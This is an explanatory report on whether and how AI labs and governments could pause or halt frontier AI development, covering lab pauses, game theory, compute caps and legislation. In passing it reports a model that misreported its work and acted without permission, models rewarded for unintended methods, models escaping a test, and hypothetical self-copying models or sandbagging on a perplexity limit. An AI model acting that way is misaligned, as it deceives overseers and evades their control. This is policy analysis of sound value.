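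Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was a delay of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts how the company revealed on 7 April that the model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic cited these abilities when it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, later found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos Preview but had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

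OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, scrapping a release it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, explains that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but was worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to going ahead without permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI moved on to future models, which it expected to be even more capable, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Scrapping a finished model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that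 safety tests can change which models OpenAI releases, but much weaker evidence that they can stop it from developing more capable ones.

OpenAI came closer to halting development in the summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed down because it wanted time to secure its research computers, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence of alignment. On 18 August,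 its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued.

That run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. The launch came 27 days after the first warning.

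OpenAI deserves some credit for acting before it was sure. Its pause is also evidence that a leading company can stop a large part of its training, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI alone judged when it was safe to resume. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further safeguards backed up those refusals. A rule that requires only "sufficiently" small risks does not settle whether 80 per cent would have been enough.

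A change OpenAI made over the summer could shorten the time it takes to stop an individual run. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule expects them to pause when in doubt. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers, so a rival that skips it saves money.

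### Promises withdrawn and teams rearranged

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covered both development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits the promise to pause.

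Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. In a post quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive made the same point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member wrote that flexible responses were better than binding the company in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provision for external review. Anthropic (2026) presented these as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

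The argument is sound if rivals would continue even if Anthropic stopped, and if Anthropic's place among the leaders makes AI safer. But any company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. It is also a stronger argument against a long halt than a short one, because a company three months ahead can pause for about three months before anyone overtakes it.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider all such promises worthless. A public policy still has some value, because it lets people notice when a company changes it. But a promise to stop matters most when keeping it is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to rewrite it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May. The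 company said in November that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days before OpenAI's announcement that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models. Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safety had not changed.

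On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped promise. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The signatures are evidence that people distrust the company's decisions, not that its models are unusually unsafe, since Anthropic's models were among the least likely to cheat in Gray Swan's tests. Anthropic's explanation in February answers the complaint about the promise only for people who agree that a careful company does more good by staying in the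 race.

Critics worried about who at OpenAI would make the next decision to stop. In August the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle different risks. This may put the people who assess a model closer to those who build it, but it could also make them less independent. The August pause came after the reported change, which is a reason not to give that change too much weight. Around the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness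 Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

### Why companies are afraid to pause alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers stand for how good each result is for them, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. Neither gains by breaking it, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. But a company that pauses alone gets the worst result, so if A expects B to race, A should race too. Two companies that both want to pause can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to pause.

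How much trust they need depends on the numbers. If B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Small changes to the game move that figure a long way:

| Change | How likely B must be to pause before A should |
|---|---|
| None | More than 67% |
| Pausing alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | More than 50% |
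| Racing together is worth 1 instead of 2 | More than 50% |
| Racing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3 | A should race even if B is certain to pause |
| The same, but anyone who races pays a penalty of 2 | Any chance at all is enough |

The fourth row is a true prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the companies' situation. Each company would break a joint pause even if it fully trusted the other, so someone has to be able to punish violations. In the original game, the companies only need to reassure each other, and inspections might be enough.

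It is hard to tell which game the companies are playing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest", but supporting a joint pause commits OpenAI to nothing until other companies agree to one. OpenAI's unilateral pause is better evidence, and suggests that a company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, even though OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the pause also kept even more of OpenAI's researchers from leaving. None of this implies that a company could withstand a year-long pause, particularly when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

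More players make agreement harder. If a company has five rivals, and each is 90 per cent likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five pause is only 59 per cent. If a pause is worth having only when everyone joins, the company would do better to race, even though each rival is likely to pause, because 59 per cent is below the two-thirds chance required in the original game.

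### Proposals for joint limits

By mid-2026 many people inside the companies wanted a way to pause AI development. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July employees of the leading companies published a letter, Pacing the Frontier, which soon had over 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives. One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, according to TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but it does not ask for a pause itself.

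OpenAI has since proposed rules that companies could adopt themselves. On 28 September, the day it confirmed it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would become safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. A safety case would allow training to continue only if the developer can argue convincingly that it is safe, whereas a capability threshold allows it to continue until a test reveals danger. Safety cases would therefore help with dangers that nobody has a test for. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because new abilities bring new complications.

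Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed joint limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that people stay in control. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, explains that the limits would rise as people became more capable and confidence in safety grew. At each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. If rivals followed the same rules, a company that stopped to meet them would fall less far behind. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or what a developer must do to pass.

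To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and gives a single number, which makes it attractive for an agreement between companies that don't want to reveal how their models work.

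Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit based on it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model can get much better at using tools or carrying out long tasks without getting better at predicting text, so a company near the limit could keep advancing through reinforcement learning. It could also game the limit by training a model to predict the test passages slightly worse than it is able to. The push towards reinforcement learning is especially worrying because OpenAI's models were sometimes rewarded in training after using unintended methods.

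These are objections to using perplexity as the only measure, which OpenAI does not propose. Adding tests of hacking, research and long tasks would close some of the gaps but would also give companies more to argue about. Someone would still have to check the results, perhaps the outside auditors that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire.

Even a perfect measure would bind only the companies that agreed to it. Developers of open-weight models are about three months behind the leaders, so if they stayed out, a joint pause much longer than that could let them take the lead. OpenAI has said it will work on industry standards with or without government support, but it also wants compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

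## Whether governments could halt development

Unlike an agreement between companies, a government order can bind developers who want to continue, as long as the government can enforce it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments can keep the option of a halt if they act soon, but that hidden chips, better training methods or a dangerous model could remove it, and nobody knows at what point. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, so he could be expected to conclude both that a halt could work and that time is short. His list of obstacles is also useful to people who don't favour a halt, because governments would need many of the same tools just to slow or steer AI development.

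### A halt based on counting chips

The halt Barnett has in mind comes from an earlier proposal that he helped to write. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition of states that caps the compute anyone may use to train a new model. They count compute in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform:

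| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The proposed cap on training compute is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires. People could still use existing models under the cap.

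To enforce the cap, the coalition would gather AI chips in monitored sites. Nobody could keep a cluster outside those sites that was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Anyone who obeyed the limit on chips could therefore break the cap on training only very slowly.

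Inspectors would at first need physical access to the monitored chips to check whether they were training new models or running old ones. Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services to find undeclared chips. Each side would do some of this checking itself because neither would trust the other.

The plan also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the checks, but allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

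The halt could last for decades, and it would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused as well but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and as a last resort it would disrupt their AI projects. Barnett says this might require military force.

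### Why training is easier to halt than inference

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Data centres of that size use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for them in satellite images and power records. Once trained, however, the model can run on a single cluster of a few chips, which might even fall within the 16-chip limit.

To control inference, governments would have to find small clusters of chips in offices, universities and private homes, as well as large data centres. They would then have to detect forbidden work on them, such as designing biological weapons, or make sure they ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this could be too difficult, and that preventing the training of dangerous models would cost far less.

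His plan therefore works only if the halt comes before anyone has trained what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model. The term covers a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. A model that can do AI research is a particular problem because its copies could discover better methods through inference alone, which a cap on training would not prevent.

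### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that would make a halt harder, in four groups. He also rates how hard it would be to reverse each of them:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
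| Weakening compute caps | | Training spreads across many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less compute, or models gain ability by running for longer |
| Dangerous models | | | Somebody trains one, releases its weights, or releases one that can survive on its own |
| Lost political feasibility | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society depends on AI; power shifts between states | |

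These ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern makes sense because everything in the last column involves knowledge or software, which nobody can take back once others have a copy. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and political obstacles can disappear when leaders change their minds.

**Untracked hardware.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. But the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors had found 99 per cent of them. If the owners of the other 200,000 managed to use them together, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in less than an hour and a half.

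Some chips are already hard to track. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he had been unaware of any diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Governments that expect a ban also have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and they may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres.

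If states no longer trusted the devices that monitor chips, they could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that no power was reaching them. This would be convincing, but it would also stop existing models from running on those chips, which would make a halt much more expensive.

Developers could get around the limit on cluster size by splitting one training run between many small clusters. With the same assumption about chip speed, a 16-chip cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so two together could break the cap on training compute in a year. A run of 10^27 operations in a year would take about 2,000 clusters, or $1 billion in chips, even if splitting the work wasted none of their capacity. An operation of that size would be hard to hide, though not impossible for a state. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing the permitted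 cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic such training might produce.

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by running it for longer on each problem, which a cap on training does not prevent. If reaching dangerous abilities this way takes a very large number of chips, the work may have to happen in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

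If a developer trains a dangerous model and then agrees to delete it, other states have no reliable way to confirm that it has done so. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model across machines and save versions as they go. Even tamper-proof logs of the training run would not prove that every copy was deleted, since somebody might have read the weights from the hardware by measuring physical signals such as its power use. The developer has the best opportunity to do this and may have the strongest motive.

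A government can still monitor the developer's chips for signs that the model is running, but a copy may have left the developer's site before the monitoring began. If the weights become public, governments cannot recall them, as with any other open-weight model. In the worst case, the model can obtain computing power and copy itself to new machines without help. Barnett cites Vermeer's study of electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns as evidence that the remaining options would be poor.

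Many of the technical problems also make a halt less politically feasible, because the harder it becomes to check on a rival, the more intrusive inspections have to be and the more likely states are to refuse them. A war between the United States and China would make even basic talks very difficult, and might convince both that they needed more advanced AI to win. A halt would also be harder to organise in a world with more centres of power, since Washington and Beijing could no longer count on bringing their allies along.

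Companies can use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and says it would arguably make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. This is one critic's reading, but if he is right, even a company that has called for a way to pause AI may resist giving a government the power to impose a pause.

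### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

The effect of algorithmic progress on a compute cap is easy to calculate once one knows the rate. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If the factor is r, the time for a fall by a factor of F is:

t = ln F / ln r

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train with today's methods, a thousand times as many as the cap allows. If better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of 3 each year, training the model would fall within the cap after 6.3 years (ln 1000 / ln 3). At a factor of 60 each year, it would take 1.7 years.

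| | Compute needed falls 3 times a year | Compute needed falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed after one year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Operations needed after two years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Time until the model fits under the cap of 10^24 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Time until nobody needs approval to train it (10^22) | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

If governments spent three years negotiating a cap of 10^24, it would still give them more than three years of protection at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would be useless more than a year before they signed it.

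Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. Aguirre proposes an international agency with the power to do this, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If methods improved at the slower rate, the agency would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capabilities steady. It would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. At the faster rate, that limit would fall to about a quarter of one chip after one year. Scher and colleagues concede that monitoring would eventually have to extend to ordinary consumer computers, which they think may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

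Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the slower rate. An invention of that size during a halt could make a cap unsafe with little warning.

The rates could change. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, a threefold annual fall would become a ninefold one, and the thousandfold fall would take 3.1 years instead of 6.3. But some methods help mainly in very large training runs, so a low cap may erode more slowly than estimates based on the largest models suggest. The halt would also make it harder to test new methods at scale. There are no reliable estimates of these effects, so a government setting a cap would have to allow for a wide range of rates.

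### Dependence and money

Barnett's plan leaves existing models in use, which limits how much a halt would harm people who depend on AI. A hospital using a 2026 model could keep using it, and would lose only the better models it might have had later. Investors have more to lose, because many of them have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some spending unrelated to AI.

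The data centres could still run existing models after a halt, so some of that value would survive. But if a halt made even a fifth of the commitments worthless, the loss would be $600 billion. Shareholders, lenders, builders, electricity companies and towns counting on the tax revenue would all have reason to oppose a halt. If the commitments doubled before governments acted, the same halt would put twice as much money at risk.

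Growing use of AI could also increase support for a halt. Barnett mentions that job losses and misuse may turn people against the technology. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next US president to back a slowdown. Some politicians have tried to stop investment in AI. In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

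### What governments had done by December 2026

No government had imposed a cap like the one Barnett describes. The United States relied mainly on promises. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and set standards for controlling their models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that followed in December. The companies have until 31 December to set up the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

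The accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Even a damning audit would not require a company to stop. But auditors could give the government information it would need to order a halt, if the auditors see models still in development and officials see their findings.

Three bills in Congress would go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December:

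| Proposal | Who would test models | What it adds | Main weakness as a way to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and required human oversight | Most measures would start only after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release | Its licence controls release, not training |
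| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A more flexible system | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the runaway train problem. It would let the government's AI testing centre limit the growth of capabilities, or of the inputs to building models, and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait its biggest problem. At the rates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 5 to 465 in that time. A compute limit written into the act today could therefore be badly out of date when it took effect. A limit on capabilities would not become outdated in the same way, but somebody would have to measure those capabilities.

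The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt almost at once. The July version of the bill, which its sponsor has since revised, included a similar power. The secretary could have suspended a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Such orders could shorten the time it takes to stop one company from years to days, but they depend on officials recognising the danger while it is still imminent.

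Two House members, one from each party, proposed another emergency power in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Their bill would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

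In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. This could cover much weaker systems than most people mean by the term. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty.

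The proposed agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would face the problem Barnett describes, because officials could watch a company erase its servers without knowing whether a copy existed elsewhere. The bill directs the United States to seek agreements with other countries, but a domestic ban would come first.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, which may improve the bill's chances, though President Trump has resisted stricter oversight and could veto it. Opinion in Congress has shifted. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the three main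 bills in December would override stronger state laws.

International coordination is the part of a halt that has advanced least. At a discussion Sanders hosted in late April 2026, the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan named three obstacles to global rules: uncertainty about the risks, technology that moves faster than governance, and rivalry between states. He nevertheless thought the United States and China had a common interest in safety. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* also reports that the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

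Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

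These talks give the two governments emergency contacts and some practice in discussing AI, but they are far from an agreement to count each other's chips. Barnett himself recommends starting small, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres and information about what each side's models can do.

### Why a halt may remain possible

The bottleneck in the supply of AI chips extends to the chipmakers' suppliers, since only a handful of companies provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore considers new chips much easier to track than those already in circulation.

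He suggests several ways to preserve this advantage without halting development. Governments could require new chips to report their location to work. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power online instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. These steps are much less burdensome than a halt, but they carry some risk. A country that cannot buy foreign chips or equipment has more reason to develop its own, and if it succeeds, inspectors have more factories to watch.

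Arms control offers a precedent for the inspections. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Large data centres, like missile silos, are few, fixed and expensive, so the precedent supports the hardware part of the plan. It is less useful for model weights, which can be copied onto a pocket-sized drive, or for research, which may leave no trace outside a laptop.

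The development of some technologies has also slowed without a formal treaty. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned technologies that had looked strategically promising and close to inevitable. He argues that restraint is probably more common than it seems, because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little for historians to study. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, points out that safety and ethical concerns have greatly slowed some technologies with substantial economic value. She adds that coordination seldom requires a world government, and that it is often enough for many people to come to want the same thing.

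Governments have a mixed record of restraint with nuclear and biological weapons. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and most countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous programme. The cases of restraint count against the claim that nobody can ever stop a powerful technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, which already earns money for its developers and becomes more useful in small steps, so a country may never face a single decision about whether to go ahead.

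Some critics doubt that compute is the right thing to control. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model after its main training run. Hooker was writing about thresholds that trigger legal duties such as reporting, which are far higher than the cap Scher and colleagues propose. A very low cap is less likely to allow a dangerous model, but it prohibits many harmless ones, and it is also affected by changes in the relationship between compute and risk.

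Governments could also misuse the powers they would need to enforce a halt. Tracking chips, monitoring computers and interviewing scientists could all serve an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more. That reply persuades only people who think superintelligence is likely without a halt, because anyone else would be accepting a definite loss of freedom to avoid a danger that might never arise.

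Barnett's standard for a successful halt is demanding as well. He wants states to be confident, perhaps for decades, that no rival is secretly training a dangerous model, and he acknowledges that much of what he proposes would be less useful to governments willing to accept less certainty. A government that wanted to delay the leading companies by six months could order a stop to their large training runs and check a few dozen data centres. It would not have to find every smuggled chip, because a small hidden project would be unlikely to overtake the leaders in that time. Developers abroad and makers of open-weight models would be a bigger constraint, because they are only months behind.

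## What the point of no return would be and whether it could be seen in time

Barnett lists 15 ways the option to halt AI could be lost, and they would not all happen at the same time. "The threshold" may mean a level of capability, a rate of progress, a degree of spread or dependence, or the loss of the power to intervene. Only the last is in itself a point of no return, and the others can come years before or after it.

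### Four kinds of threshold

OpenAI's Astra was still on the company's own machines when it reached OpenAI's Critical capability level for hacking. A model can therefore become dangerous while people still have the means to stop it.

AI research can pass a threshold of speed before any model is dangerous. Suppose governments need three years to agree on a halt, and dangerous models are nine years away at today's pace. If progress becomes three times as fast, dangerous models are three years away, so governments have to start negotiating at once, even though no model has yet done anything alarming. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a speed threshold of this kind.

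A technology can also become too widespread to withdraw while it is still harmless. Nobody could now delete every copy of the open-weight models released in 2023. This is not a problem now, but it would matter if users later found a way to make those models much more capable. Dependence can make withdrawal difficult too, since a hospital that cannot work without an AI system has a reason to keep it running whether or not it is safe.

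Finally, people can lose the power to intervene without any change in AI. A war between the United States and China would rule out a joint halt for as long as it lasted. The two governments could try again afterwards, unless AI became dangerous during the war, in which case the loss would be permanent.

| What happens | Order in which the thresholds fall |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research inside one company, and a new model escapes | Speed, capability, spread, power to intervene |
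| A company publishes a model's weights, and users later make the model dangerous | Spread, then capability and the power to intervene together |
| Society comes to rely on harmless AI, and voters reject limits on better models | Dependence, power to intervene, capability |

The point of no return depends on what people have prepared. A truck whose brakes fail on a mountain road can still stop if engineers have built an escape lane of deep gravel further down. Similarly, a government that has kept track of AI chips can wait longer to call a halt than one that has not. The timing also differs from person to person, because a researcher with no political contacts may lose all influence over AI long before a president does.

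### Why the point can come before any harm

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), defines the point of no return as the day when people who work to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks this could happen years before AI takes political control or makes the world economy grow at unheard-of rates. He gives three examples:

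- A superhuman AI is still in its box, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak AI systems have spread through the economy and capabilities are outrunning safety, but AI earns so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risks seriously.

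None of these worlds has suffered a disaster yet, and in the second and third there may not even be a dangerous system, but people have lost the ability to convince each other in time. Governments in those two worlds could still order a halt, so they have not passed the point of no return in Barnett's sense, which concerns what governments are able to do. Whether governments cannot act or never will makes little difference to someone planning a campaign, but it matters a great deal to the claim that AI has become unstoppable, because voters and politicians sometimes change their minds.

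Kokotajlo compares his idea to a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about climate change. The effects of climate change arrive so late that people could commit themselves to a catastrophe long before they experience it, so Ord advises them to focus on the time when they can still act.

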